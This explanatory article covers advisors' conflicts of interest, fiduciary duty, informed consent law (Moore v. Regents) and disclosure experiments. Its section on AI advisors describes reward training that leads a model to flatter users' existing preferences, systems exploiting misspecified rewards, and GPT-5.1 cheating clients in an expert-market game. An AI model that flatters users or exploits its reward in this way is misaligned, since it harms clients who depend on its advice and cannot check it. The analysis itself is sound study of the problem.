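# Fiduciary duty and informed consent for advisors with a stake in the outcome

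## What it means for an advisor to have a stake

Fiduciary duty and informed consent are two of the main legal protections for people who act on someone else's judgement. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or lawyer, is a person or firm that the law requires to act for another's benefit within a relationship of trust. Informed consent is agreement that a capable person gives freely, understanding what matters to the decision. Both are harder to secure when the advisor stands to gain from the advice. A surgeon may earn a fee for each operation, a lawyer may take a share of the damages, and a broker may earn a commission on one fund but not another.

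AI systems now give medical, legal and financial advice, so an advisor can be any person, firm or AI system whose recommendation someone relies on. The client is whoever receives the advice and bears its results, such as a patient, an investor or a chatbot user. Some AI advisors learn from a score that depends on what users do after the advice, or on how things turn out for them. It is an open question how far fiduciary duty and informed consent fit that case.

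### Why clients rely on advice they cannot check

People go to an advisor because the advisor knows more than they do, but that same gap in knowledge makes it hard for them to tell good advice from bad. Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that a client cannot judge an advisor's competence before choosing one, or the quality of the work afterwards. Economists call such services credence goods, meaning goods that a buyer may be unable to assess even after using them. For example, a patient whose back stops hurting after an operation may never learn whether rest would have worked as well.

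*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) describes three ways an expert can exploit knowing more than the client: undertreatment (providing a service too small to solve the problem), overtreatment (providing a bigger service than the problem needs) and overcharging (billing for more than the expert did). Field studies have found that undertreatment and overcharging are widespread. Lawsuits offer limited protection because clients often cannot prove fraud or negligence.

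The standard laboratory model of such a market shows the size of the loss. Each client has a big problem or a small one, with equal chances, and a solution is worth 10 to her. The expert has one treatment that costs him 6 and solves either problem, and another that costs him 2 and solves only the small one. A client who stays away keeps 1.6. With no rules, a selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher of his two prices, p. Clients foresee this and expect 0.5 × 10 − p from a visit, so they come only if p is 3 or less (prices are whole numbers). Competition pushes the price down to 3, and the client averages 2 and the expert 1. If the law makes the expert solve whatever problem the client has, the price settles at 5, the client averages 5, and the expert still earns 1. Their combined gain is then 6 instead of 3, so the client's inability to check halves the value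 of the trade.

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran the game with human experts and clients and found that, without any rules, the market created more value than the theory predicts, partly because some experts were honest even when cheating would have earned them more. An advisor's own interest therefore does not determine the advice, but the client has no good way of knowing whether her expert is one of the honest ones.

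### A stake in the choice and a stake in the result

An advisor can have a stake in different things. Suppose a client must choose between two funds. Fund A will earn her $1,000 and fund B will earn her $900, but only the advisor knows this.

Suppose a client would gain $1,000 from fund A and $900 from fund B. If the advisor earns $50 when she buys B and nothing when she buys A, the advisor has a stake in the choice, which means gaining when the client picks a particular option, whatever happens afterwards. If the advisor instead takes 10% of the client's gain, the advisor has a stake in the result. A then pays the advisor $100 and B pays $90, so in this case the advisor has a reason to recommend the better fund. But after the fee the client keeps $900 from A, the same amount she would have kept from B if the fund company had paid the commission.

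Results are often slow to arrive or hard to see, so employers and firms tend to pay advisors based on a measured outcome, a recorded figure used in place of the result. For example, an advisor might earn $5 for each point of a ten-point satisfaction score that the client fills in the same afternoon. The client already prefers fund B when she arrives. She gives a 9 if the advisor agrees with her and a 7 if he persuades her to choose fund A.

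| How the advisor earns | Pay if the client picks A | Pay if she picks B | Advice the pay favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 commission on B only | $0 | $50 | B |
| 10% of the client's gain | $100 | $90 | A |
| $5 per point of satisfaction | $35 | $45 | B |

Nobody set out to sell B under the satisfaction scheme. The advisor could also earn a high score honestly, by explaining A so well that the client is delighted with it. But flattery takes less work and can earn the same score.

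Most advisors care about more than money. Suppose the advisor on commission values each dollar of the client's gain at *w* dollars of his own. Recommending A costs him $50 and brings the client an extra $100, so he recommends A if 100*w* is more than 50, meaning he cares more than half as much about her money as about his own. Many people would care that much. But if A were only $10 better for her, he would have to care more than five times as much about her money as about his own. A modest payment can therefore decide close calls even for a fairly decent advisor. Many decisions in research and patient care are close calls, according to the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter from a US expert committee on medicine.

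The same committee defines a conflict of interest in the usual way, as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest, such as the doctor's income or reputation, will unduly influence the doctor's judgement about a primary interest, such as the patient's welfare. The conflict exists whether or not the doctor gives way to it. Doctors sometimes take offence at this and ask critics to look at their motives or actual decisions instead. The committee replies that outsiders can rarely establish a motive, most patients cannot judge a decision, and those who can may do so only after the damage is done. Doctors may also be influenced without noticing, and research suggests that even small gifts can have an effect.

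### Duties and standards

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) describes fiduciary law as concerning relationships in which one party has discretion over matters central to another's welfare and the other cannot protect herself adequately. Who counts as a fiduciary is a separate legal question, and scholars disagree about whether AI companies do. The two most important duties are loyalty and care. The duty of loyalty forbids the fiduciary to put his own interest, or a third party's, ahead of the client's. An advisor who recommends fund B for the sake of the $50 breaches this duty, however well he knows the funds. The duty of care requires the fiduciary to advise competently and after adequate inquiry, so an advisor who recommends B because he never looked at A breaches it even if he earns nothing from the recommendation.

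A fiduciary can breach the duty of loyalty without causing a loss. Lange's example is a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits. She has broken her duty even if the venture succeeds, because the wrong was making the decision under a conflict of interest.

US investment advisors owe both duties under federal law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, explained the duty of loyalty in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019). The advisor must either eliminate any conflict that might sway the advice "consciously or unconsciously" or disclose it fully and fairly enough for the client to give informed consent. Under this reading, an advisor can sometimes keep the stake if the client consents.

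Other rules apply to the recommendation itself. A suitability rule requires the advice to fit the client's circumstances, though it need not be the best available. Under the suitability rule of FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, a broker must have a reasonable basis for thinking an investment suits the customer's age, wealth, experience and tolerance for risk. Both funds in the example could easily meet that standard. FINRA says in its guidance that a broker need not recommend the least expensive investment. It also interprets the rule as forbidding brokers to put their own interests first, and gives examples of brokers who did. One urged customers to borrow money to buy more shares so that he would earn more commission. Another recommended the new issues his firm was pushing in order to keep his job.

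On its face, a best-interest rule is stricter than a suitability rule, because it requires that the advice serve the client's interest and that the advisor not put his own first. In 2019 the SEC adopted a best-interest rule for US brokers who make recommendations to ordinary customers. Its current text appears as *Regulation best interest* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. FINRA's suitability rule does not apply to recommendations covered by the SEC rule. FINRA had already interpreted "suitable" to include much of what "best interest" means, so the two standards differ less in practice than their names suggest.

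Informed consent comes mainly from medicine. *Informed Consent in Research* (2022), part of the American Medical Association's ethics code, makes consent valid, with some exceptions, only if it is voluntary and the person has the capacity to give it and understands the subject well enough. An advisor must disclose any material fact, meaning one that a reasonable client would want to weigh before deciding. A $50 commission on one of two similar funds looks material under any interpretation of that standard.

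### How reward gives a language model something like a stake

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, determine those probabilities. The developer, the company that trains the model, first sets them by having it predict a vast amount of existing writing. That produces fluent text but not reliably helpful answers, so the developer goes on to train with a reward, a number that training pushes the model to increase. The model writes several answers to a question, each answer receives a score, and an algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In its simplest form one step looks like this:

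change in parameters ∝ (*r* − *b*) × ∇ log *p*(answer | question)

Here *r* is the reward for this answer and *b* is the average reward for answers to the same question. The last term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make this answer more probable. Each step makes the answer more likely if *r* is above *b* and less likely if it is below, and training repeats this step many times.

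The score can come from many sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and a second model is trained to predict their preferences. A program may check whether a piece of code runs. The score may also depend on the ratings users leave, whether they return the next day, what they buy, or how their investments do. An outcome-trained advisor is an AI model whose reward depends on what users do after its advice, or on how things turn out for them.

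Suppose such a model advises the client who likes fund B. It starts out recommending each fund half the time, and the reward is the same satisfaction score, 9 for agreeing and 7 for arguing. The average is 8, so each "B" answer gets a push of +1 and each "A" answer a push of −1. After enough steps, the model nearly always says B to clients who like B. The $1,000 and the $900 never enter the calculation. A developer could reward the client's actual gain instead, which would come closer to a stake in the result, but someone must still decide when to measure the gain and whether to count the risk she took. Because training can use only a recorded number, the nearest human comparison is the advisor who is paid on a measured outcome, although a reward for sales of fund B would reproduce the commission fairly exactly.

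Computer scientists have long worried that such a number can diverge from the goal behind it. Kolt cites a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues in which more capable systems often exploited a badly specified reward, scoring higher on the number but lower on the real aim. Lange distinguishes three kinds of measure a developer might use. Feedback that tracks the user's benefit creates no conflict. A satisfaction score tracks that benefit imperfectly, and relying on it is at first a failure of care. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows how the score misleads and leaves it alone because correcting it would reduce engagement. Measures of retention or revenue create a conflict from the start, because they tie the developer's design decisions to its own income.

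One weakness in the comparison with a human advisor is that the model owns nothing and nobody pays it. Kolt thinks pay incentives designed for people will not carry over to models, and quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey on robots: "They will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize." The timing also differs, because a broker has no reason to push a fund once the firm drops the commission on it, while a model that learned to recommend the fund keeps doing so after the rewards stop, until someone retrains it. Lange makes the related argument that a commission is separate from the advice it distorts, whereas the engagement measure in a commercial AI assistant is also the training objective. That seems right once training is over, but before it starts the developer can still choose a different measure.

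So the likeness has to be tested, and some evidence suggests that ownership matters less than one might think. Erlei and Meub filled every role in their expert market with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. When the instructions gave the expert no particular objective, it set out to cheat clients where the rules allowed, much as it did when told to be selfish. Telling it to dislike unequal outcomes, or to care about everyone's total gain, nearly ended the dishonesty. The model had no use for the money in any version. This was a stylised game, though, and the objective was written in the prompt, the instructions a model receives before it starts, so anyone with access could read it. A reward acts earlier, during training, and leaves no such text. Researchers have begun to run experiments on that harder case.

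Clients are no better able to check an AI advisor than a human one. Lange notes that users cannot see the training data or the developer's evaluations, or verify for themselves that the system works in their interest.

### Four kinds of safeguard

The many remedies tried in law, the professions and experiments for an advisor's stake fall into four types. Each can be applied to the advisor with the $50 commission.

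1. Tell the client. The advisor says, "I earn $50 if you choose B." The commission stays, and the client has to work out how far to discount the advice, which is hard for someone who could not judge it in the first place.
2. Get the client's consent. She must also understand the arrangement and be free to refuse it, so she needs some real alternative, such as another advisor.
3. Judge the advice by a standard. A court or regulator asks whether B suited her, or whether it served her best interest, and can penalise the advisor if it did not. Someone has to be able to tell.
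4. Limit or remove the stake. The firm pays the same $50 on either fund, or the client pays a flat fee, or the law bans the commission.

Actual rules mix these. The US best-interest rule for brokers requires written disclosure of the material facts about a conflict and sets a standard of care for each recommendation. It also makes firms mitigate incentives that could lead an individual broker to put his own or the firm's interests ahead of the client's. Firms must eliminate only a few incentives outright: sales contests, quotas and bonuses that reward selling particular securities within a limited period. They can keep an ordinary commission on fund B, with no deadline attached, if they disclose and mitigate it.

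## Moore v. Regents: consent to treatment by a doctor who stands to profit

In 1990 a California court had to decide whether a patient's consent to treatment still counts when the doctor has kept quiet about his own interest in it. The court built its answer on the older question of how much a doctor must tell a patient about the treatment itself.

### What a doctor must tell the patient

For the first half of the twentieth century, American courts treated medical treatment without consent as battery, which means touching someone without permission. A surgeon committed battery if he operated on the left ear when the patient had agreed to surgery on the right. But a patient who agreed to an operation without knowing its dangers had still agreed to it, so a battery claim gave her little help. Koch (2024), in *Reimagining Informed Consent*, traces how courts moved such complaints into negligence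 law from 1957 onwards and began to ask whether the doctor had told the patient enough. At first, "enough" meant whatever other doctors in the area customarily told their patients.

Two decisions in 1972 changed the standard for what a doctor must disclose. In *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 19-year-old with back pain had an operation that carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. The surgeon did not mention the risk because he feared it would put the patient off, and the patient was left paralysed. The federal appeals court in Washington held that accepting treatment is a personal decision, so a doctor must disclose whatever a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think significant. The Supreme Court of California took the same view in *Cobbs v. Grant*, stressing the patient's "abject dependence" on the doctor for information. Koch reports that about half of US jurisdictions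 now use this test of a material fact, while others still go by medical custom.

Britain followed in 2015 with *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, so there was a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her about this risk, partly because she thought most women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

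An American patient who sues for lack of informed consent must prove four things:

1. The doctor had a duty to disclose the information.
2. The doctor failed to disclose it.
3. The patient suffered harm, usually physical.
4. The failure caused the harm.

The fourth requires the patient to show that proper disclosure would have led them to refuse the treatment, and that the treatment caused the injury. In nearly every state, courts decide whether the patient would have refused by asking what a reasonable patient would have done, because they distrust what an injured person says with hindsight. A patient who would have refused therefore loses if a reasonable patient would have gone ahead.

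### What John Moore's doctor did not say

In *Moore v. The Regents of the University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California extended the reasoning of those cases from undisclosed dangers of the treatment to a danger that came from the doctor. John Moore had hairy-cell leukaemia, a cancer of the blood. In October 1976 Dr David Golde of the UCLA Medical Center told him that he had reason to fear for his life and should have his spleen removed, and Moore signed a consent form. According to Moore's complaint, Golde already knew that blood products like Moore's could have great commercial and scientific value. Before the operation Golde gave written instructions for taking parts of the spleen to a research unit, but did not tell Moore.

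Over the next seven years Moore travelled repeatedly from Seattle to Los Angeles, because Golde told him that his health required it and that the procedures could be done only there. At these visits Golde took blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm. By 1979 Golde had used Moore's white blood cells to create a cell line, a culture that can reproduce indefinitely. The university patented it, naming Golde and a researcher, Shirley Quan, as the inventors. The biotechnology firm Genetics Institute made Golde a paid consultant with rights to 75,000 shares, and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000 over three years. The drug company Sandoz later joined the deal and added $110,000. When Moore asked whether his cells had commercial value, the defendants told him they had none.

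The defendants argued before trial that Moore had no claim even if his allegations were true, so the court assumed they were. It held that a doctor seeking consent must disclose any personal interest unrelated to the patient's health, "whether research or economic", that may affect his medical judgement. A doctor is supposed to weigh a treatment's benefits to the patient against its risks to the patient. If he also counts the benefit to his research, he may order a test that does the patient little or no good. A reasonable patient would want to know about that possibility, so it is material in the same way as a risk of paralysis. Moore could sue either for breach of fiduciary duty or for lack of informed consent.

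Golde replied that research on cells already outside the body cannot hurt the patient. The court agreed, but only if the doctor had no research plans when he recommended the procedure, because such plans might have influenced the recommendation, "consciously or unconsciously". Moore did not have to show that the operation was unnecessary. It seems to have helped him. The university's patent application recorded that his spleen was grossly enlarged and that he improved after its removal. A doctor can therefore breach this duty while giving good advice, like the trustee in Lange's example.

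The court acknowledged that learning of a doctor's financial interests might distract a patient from his health. *Cobbs* had allowed doctors to withhold some details that would seriously upset a patient. But that exception assumes the doctor is thinking only of the patient, and the court would not let doctors use it to conceal their own interests.

### The property claim and the dissents

Moore also wanted a share of the profits. He sued for conversion, which means interfering with someone else's property, arguing that he still owned his cells after they left his body. The majority found no precedent for this. California law also required the disposal of human tissue after scientific use, which left a patient with few of an owner's usual rights. And the patent covered the cell line, which the majority considered the researchers' invention and distinct from the cells taken from Moore.

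The majority worried mainly that conversion liability would reach other scientists. A person can be liable for conversion without knowing that the property belonged to someone else, so a researcher who ordered a sample from a cell bank in good faith could be sued. The duty to disclose did not expose such researchers to liability, and the majority thought it protected patients well enough, since a patient who knows of a conflict can refuse treatment or find another doctor. Justice Arabian agreed with the result but was more troubled by the morality of treating human tissue as something to sell, a question he wanted the legislature to settle.

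Justice Mosk dissented, calling the threat of a lawsuit over non-disclosure "largely a paper tiger", mainly because causation would be hard to prove. Moore had leukaemia and an enlarged spleen, and the operation saved or at least prolonged his life. Mosk argued that no jury would believe a reasonable person in Moore's place would have refused it because the surgeon's colleague had plans for the tissue. He also objected that the majority's rule let a patient refuse the use of his cells but not agree to it in return for a share of the proceeds.

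Justice Broussard, who would also have allowed the property claim, thought Mosk underrated the duty to disclose. Moore could still win by showing that he would have refused some of the later visits, which seems much easier than showing that he would have kept his spleen. Broussard also argued that a patient suing over a conflict of interest should not have to prove he would have refused treatment, only that the doctor's silence caused him some loss for which a court could award damages. The majority established the duty to disclose but did not settle which losses would count.

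### Where the rule stops

The duty in *Moore* falls on the doctor who treats the patient. The university, Quan and the two companies owed Moore no such duty of their own, although a court might hold them responsible for what Golde did. Mosk pointed out that people outside the doctor–patient relationship may play a larger part in the exploitation, and profit more from it, than the doctor does. Something similar could happen with an AI advisor, because the developer chooses the reward but a different company may deal with the client.

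The court said that a doctor's financial interest might play so small a part in a recommendation that it would not be material, although LSU Law's *Financial Conflicts of Interest* describes *Moore* as requiring full disclosure whenever a doctor has a financial conflict with a patient. The court also used "fiduciary" in a narrow sense. Golde had to disclose facts material to Moore's medical decision, but he was not Moore's financial adviser and had no duty to look after Moore's money. Under the decision, Golde could have kept his shares if he had told Moore about them and obtained his consent.

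Golde's interest gave him a reason to do more to his patient, whereas a health plan can give a doctor a reason to do less, for example by paying a bonus for making few referrals to specialists. Morris argues in *Dissing Disclosure* that such payments call for a wider duty of disclosure, so that patients hear about medically appropriate treatments even when their insurance will not cover them. Courts have been divided on this issue.

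*Shea v. Esensten* (1997) went furthest towards requiring disclosure. Patrick Shea had chest pains and a family history of heart disease, but his doctor persuaded him that he did not need a cardiologist, even though Shea had offered to pay for one himself. Shea did not know that his health plan rewarded doctors for limiting referrals. He died a few months later. A federal appeals court held that ERISA, the federal law on workplace benefits, required the plan to tell him about the incentive.

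In *Neade v. Portes* (2000), the Supreme Court of Illinois considered a similar claim against a doctor. Anthony Neade died of a heart attack after his doctor declined to order a test of his arteries. The doctor's practice stood to share in any money that Neade's health plan did not spend on tests and referrals. The court refused to recognise a separate claim for failing to disclose this incentive, because it duplicated the ordinary claim for malpractice. Under that approach, a patient cannot sue a doctor who hides the incentive but provides competent care, which is hard to reconcile with *Moore*.

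The US Supreme Court considered the incentives themselves in *Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000). The doctors in Cynthia Herdrich's health plan owned it and shared its yearly profits. One of them found an inflamed mass in her abdomen and made her wait eight days for a scan at a clinic they ran, and her appendix burst in the meantime. Herdrich won $35,000 for malpractice, but the Court unanimously rejected her claim that the arrangement breached a fiduciary duty under ERISA. It reasoned that such plans have to ration care to exist and that Congress had encouraged them. It did not decide whether a plan must disclose its incentives.

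### How patients react when they know

*Moore* rests on the idea that a reasonable patient would want to know about a doctor's interests. Surveys suggest that many do, but that fewer would change their decision because of them. For *Patients' Views on Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Trials* (2006), Hampson, Agrawal and colleagues interviewed 253 of the 272 patients they approached in cancer trials at five US centres. Only two were very worried that their researcher might have ties to the company whose drug they were taking, and 80% were not worried at all. Between 70% and 82% would still have joined the trial, and between 9% and 14% would not, depending on whether the researcher received royalties, consulting fees, shares or speaking fees. While 31% thought researchers should have to disclose their financial ties, whatever the amount, another 40% thought they should have to disclose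 only the system for overseeing those ties.

These answers may reflect the patients' situation as much as the conflicts themselves. Everyone in the survey had already joined a trial, and more than 96% said they completely trusted their doctor. Of those who were not worried about their researcher, 48% had never thought about such ties before. More than a third of all the patients would have taken part anyway because they had no alternative or because it was the way to see the best specialist. Worry rose with education, from 8% of patients who stopped at high school to 31% of those with graduate training.

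Patients with other illnesses gave similar answers. For *The limits of disclosure*, Grady and colleagues (2006) interviewed people who had taken part in studies at the US National Institutes of Health. Most wanted to know about researchers' financial interests, but very few said the information would affect their decisions, and many assumed that the institution was dealing with any conflict. *Research subjects want to know investigators' financial ties* (O'Reilly, 2009) reports that a five-year, $3 million project found that disclosure usually increased trust, which is a problem if disclosure is meant to warn people. The project's researchers said that disclosure should not be the only safeguard.

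Some conflicts of interest do discourage people from joining a trial. *An Argument Against Embedding Conflicts of Interest Disclosures in Informed Consent* (Boozang, Coleman and Greenwood, 2011) describes an experiment in which Weinfurt and colleagues gave 470 adults with heart disease a consent form for an imaginary drug trial. They were significantly less willing to join when told that the researcher had invested in the drug company, but being told that he received a payment for each participant to cover research costs made no difference.

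Spece and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Method for Materiality*, tested whether such a warning helps people decide well. They had 691 people imagine that a cardiologist had recommended a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. For some participants the risk of going without the stent was high, and for others it was low. Some also learned that the cardiologist was an owner of the hospital where he would do the procedure. Those who learned this were significantly less likely to accept the stent, but they were no better at telling whether they needed it.

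Whether that kind of caution helps depends on how often doctors give bad advice. Suppose a doctor recommends stents to 100 patients, 80 of whom need one, and the disclosure makes one in ten refuse, whether or not they need one. Then 2 people avoid an unnecessary procedure and 8 turn down one they needed. If only 20 of the patients needed a stent, 8 would avoid an unnecessary procedure and 2 would turn down one they needed.

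Disclosure had less effect in a field trial than in the imagined cases. Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021), in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, studied 1,903 patients at a large US hospital whose doctors had each earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. A randomly chosen group received a disclosure of these ties in their appointment reminder. They missed or cancelled appointments about as often as the other patients. Among the 867 patients who answered a survey after their visit, those who had received the disclosure knew more about their doctor's ties but trusted the doctor and the hospital about as much as the others did. The trial did not measure whether patients questioned a particular prescription or operation, which is where a warning would matter most. Laboratory experiments have examined more directly how people adjust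 to advice from someone with a conflict.

### How much patients understand

A disclosure can help only if the patient understands it, and research on ordinary medical risks suggests that patients often don't. Koch cites one study in which patients recalled 26.5% of the risks twenty minutes after the consent discussion, and another in which the average patient recalled 18%. In a study of people who had agreed to cataract surgery, 61% did not know what a cataract was and 43% thought the operation carried no risk, although they had received an explanation and written information. Koch acknowledges that recall is an imperfect measure, since a patient may understand a risk well enough to decide and then forget the details. But the patients who thought cataract surgery carried no risk had misunderstood something important.

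Conflicts of interest may be even harder for patients to understand than medical risks. A patient can see why a 1% chance of paralysis matters, but seeing why a doctor's shares matter takes another step of reasoning. Weinfurt and colleagues found that people rarely understood brief statements about financial interests in consent forms. Longer explanations helped people understand the definitions, but even those who understood them did not always see why the information was relevant.

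### Does the consent form help?

Boozang and colleagues conclude from such findings that consent forms for clinical trials should not routinely disclose conflicts of interest. They accept that participants have a moral right to the information. But the forms are already so long that readers miss important medical facts, and most people cannot tell whether a given payment is serious or trivial. A very ill patient may also see no alternative to the trial, in which case she cannot act on the information. Some participants take a researcher's investment as a sign that he believes in the drug.

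Boozang and colleagues would instead eliminate serious conflicts and publish minor ones elsewhere, such as on hospital websites. They would ban payment in the sponsor's shares, as well as the finder's fees that companies pay to people who refer patients to a trial. In a 2006 survey of 300 trial coordinators, nearly a third had worked on studies that paid such fees. Boozang and colleagues think their approach is compatible with *Moore*. A patient can win only if a reasonable person would have refused after hearing of the conflict, and any conflict that serious should already have been eliminated.

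That argument works only if someone actually eliminates the serious conflicts. Boozang and colleagues themselves recount the case of Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old who died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. His father learned only afterwards that the lead researcher had founded, and owned stock in, a company that gave the university $4 million a year for gene-therapy research. Until institutions can be relied on to stop such arrangements, leaving them off the consent form removes one of the few chances patients have to learn about them.

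Spece and colleagues also disagree about the law. Participants in their experiment acted on the cardiologist's ownership of the hospital, so they regard that ownership as material and argue that doctors probably already have a duty to disclose such interests. But the experiment concerned a treatment that patients could easily decline, while Boozang and colleagues were writing about clinical trials, which some patients see as their last hope. The case for telling the patient directly seems strongest when she can go to another doctor.

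Koch would still require disclosure but also require that the patient understand it. Under her rule, a doctor would breach the duty if the particular patient did not understand the risks, benefits and alternatives when consenting. The doctor would have to check the patient's understanding, perhaps by asking the patient to repeat the information in their own words, and record the result. Patients who preferred not to know could waive the requirement. Koch thinks present law encourages doctors to protect themselves from lawsuits by disclosing more information, even when this leaves the patient more confused.

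Koch cites an objection from the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan that understanding is a good aim, but valid consent should not depend on achieving it. A doctor can control what she says but not entirely what the patient takes in. The rule would also take time, and Koch cites an estimate that doctors spend less than 5% of a typical visit giving patients information. She also accepts that there is no agreed way to measure understanding. She replies that a patient who does not understand her options has not really made a choice, and that more time spent on the discussion is the best predictor of understanding.

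Koch's list of what a patient must understand does not include the doctor's own interests. Adding them would mean checking that the patient understands how those interests could have changed the advice. Her being able to repeat that the doctor owns shares would show very little. Even a patient who understood this might not know whether the advice had changed in her case. In the stent experiment, participants who were also warned that this kind of ownership had been linked to biased prescribing judged their need for the procedure no better than the other participants did.

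## The coin-jar experiments: does disclosing a conflict protect the client?

A client who learns that her advisor profits from one of her options has to decide how much to discount his advice. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out what two perfectly rational people would do in this situation. Later experiments put real people in the same situation, and clients often did worse with disclosure than without it.

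### What a perfectly rational client would do

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the advisor knows a number and the client has to estimate it. Suppose the number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The client's loss is the square of her error, so doubling her error quadruples her loss. The advisor wants her estimate to be 0.1 too high, and his loss is the square of the estimate's distance from that target. Both of them know all this, so the conflict is fully disclosed.

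The advisor cannot credibly report the exact number. If the client believed him, he would add 0.1. If she expected that and subtracted 0.1, he would add 0.2, and so on. But she can believe him if he says only that the number is "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". Her best estimate is then the middle of the range he names, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the number is exactly 0.3, he wants her to say 0.4, which is halfway between those two estimates, so he doesn't mind which message he sends. If the number is 0.2, he wants her to say 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he truthfully says "below". For any number above 0.3, he prefers 0.65 and truthfully says "above".

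The dividing line has to be at 0.3. If it were at 0.5, the client would answer 0.25 or 0.75. An advisor who knew the number was 0.45 would want her to say 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so he would falsely say "above".

Adding a third message doesn't work either. Each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the advisor's bias, or 0.4 here, for him to be indifferent at each dividing line. Two ranges of 0.3 and 0.7 fit between 0 and 1, but with three, the upper two would have to be wider than 0.4 and 0.8, which already total more than 1. Three messages become possible only if the bias is below 1/12, and with a bias of 1/4 or more the client should ignore the advisor.

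With two messages, the client's average squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 without advice, so a conflicted advisor's advice is still worth having. But a trusting client who didn't know about the conflict would do better still. The advisor would overstate the number by at most 0.1, she would believe him, and her average squared error would be about 0.009. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, cite the model for the view that disclosure would probably work well among rational people. Whether disclosure helps depends on the size of the bias. If the advisor wanted the estimate to be 0.5 too high, a trusting client's average squared error would be 0.167, twice that of a client who ignored him.

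### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure on people who were not perfectly rational. Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the details. The 147 participants, all Carnegie Mellon University students, acted as advisors or clients. Advisors examined six jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Clients saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. For each jar, an advisor wrote down a suggested value, and the experimenter passed it to a randomly chosen client before she made her own estimate.

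Clients earned $5 for an estimate within 50 cents of the true value, less for a bigger error, and nothing if they were more than $5 off. Some advisors were paid on the same scale, and their clients knew it. The others earned more the further the client's estimate exceeded the true value, up to $5.50. Half of the clients with these advisors were not told about the conflict. The other half read, in large bold type under the advisor's suggestion, that the advisor was paid according to how high their estimate was.

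The jars held $18.16 on average. The table gives the average results per jar.

| | Advisor paid for accuracy | Paid for high estimates, secretly | Paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
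| Client's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Advisor's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisors with a secret conflict inflated their suggestions by about $3 over what they privately believed, and those with a disclosed conflict by about $7. Clients who were warned of the conflict made estimates about $2.50 further from the suggestions, but the suggestions themselves had risen by $4.

In the table, clients who received the disclosure were, oddly, almost exactly right on average. Most participants underestimated what was in the jars, so the inflated advice happened to push the average towards the truth. But individual estimates were more scattered, and clients earn nothing for being right on average. Cain therefore also calculated what everyone would have earned if the jars had held what the unconflicted advisors thought they held. By that measure, clients would have earned $2.42 with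 an unconflicted advisor, $1.89 with a secret conflict and $1.42 with a disclosed one. The loss from disclosure is statistically significant on this measure, but narrowly misses the usual threshold on actual earnings. Each group also had only 21 to 24 advisors.

### House prices and a partial replication

A critic could object that the clients knew too little about the jars to protect themselves, and that discounting the advice often took them further from the truth. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, answered this objection by replacing the jars with four houses sold in Pittsburgh. Clients saw a photograph, a map and facts such as the floor area, while advisors also saw the tax valuation and recent prices of similar houses. Each of the 135 clients kept the same advisor throughout, and before the third and fourth houses everyone learned what the previous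 one had sold for. Advisors who had to disclose a conflict wrote the disclosure by hand.

The houses sold for about $190,000 on average. Unconflicted advisors suggested about $204,000, those with a secret conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000. This time the disclosure clearly made clients more sceptical, and they took about $26,000 off the advice instead of $11,000, but this still didn't make up for the more inflated advice. Clients earned $0.87 per house when the conflict was disclosed, compared with $1.37 when it was secret and $1.86 when there was none.

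Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated the clients' half of the coin-jar experiment online, using photographs of jars and simulated advice based on the averages from the original. He measured errors against what the original unconflicted advisors had thought the jars held. Clients' estimates were off by $3.56 with unconflicted advice, $4.85 when the conflict was secret and $6.49 when it was disclosed. The last group also received the most inflated advice, so the result confirms that a warning does not make up for the extra inflation. Because the advice was simulated, the experiment does not test whether real advisors would inflate their advice again.

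Robertson also included a group that received no advice, and its average error was $9.76. Clients were therefore better off with badly biased advice than with none, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. Robertson concludes that banning conflicted advisors could hurt clients unless unconflicted ones replace them. But he expects the opposite where advisors know little more than their clients, as may be true of stockbrokers who pick shares. Those clients lose little if a disclosure drives them away from the advice.

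### Why the advice gets worse

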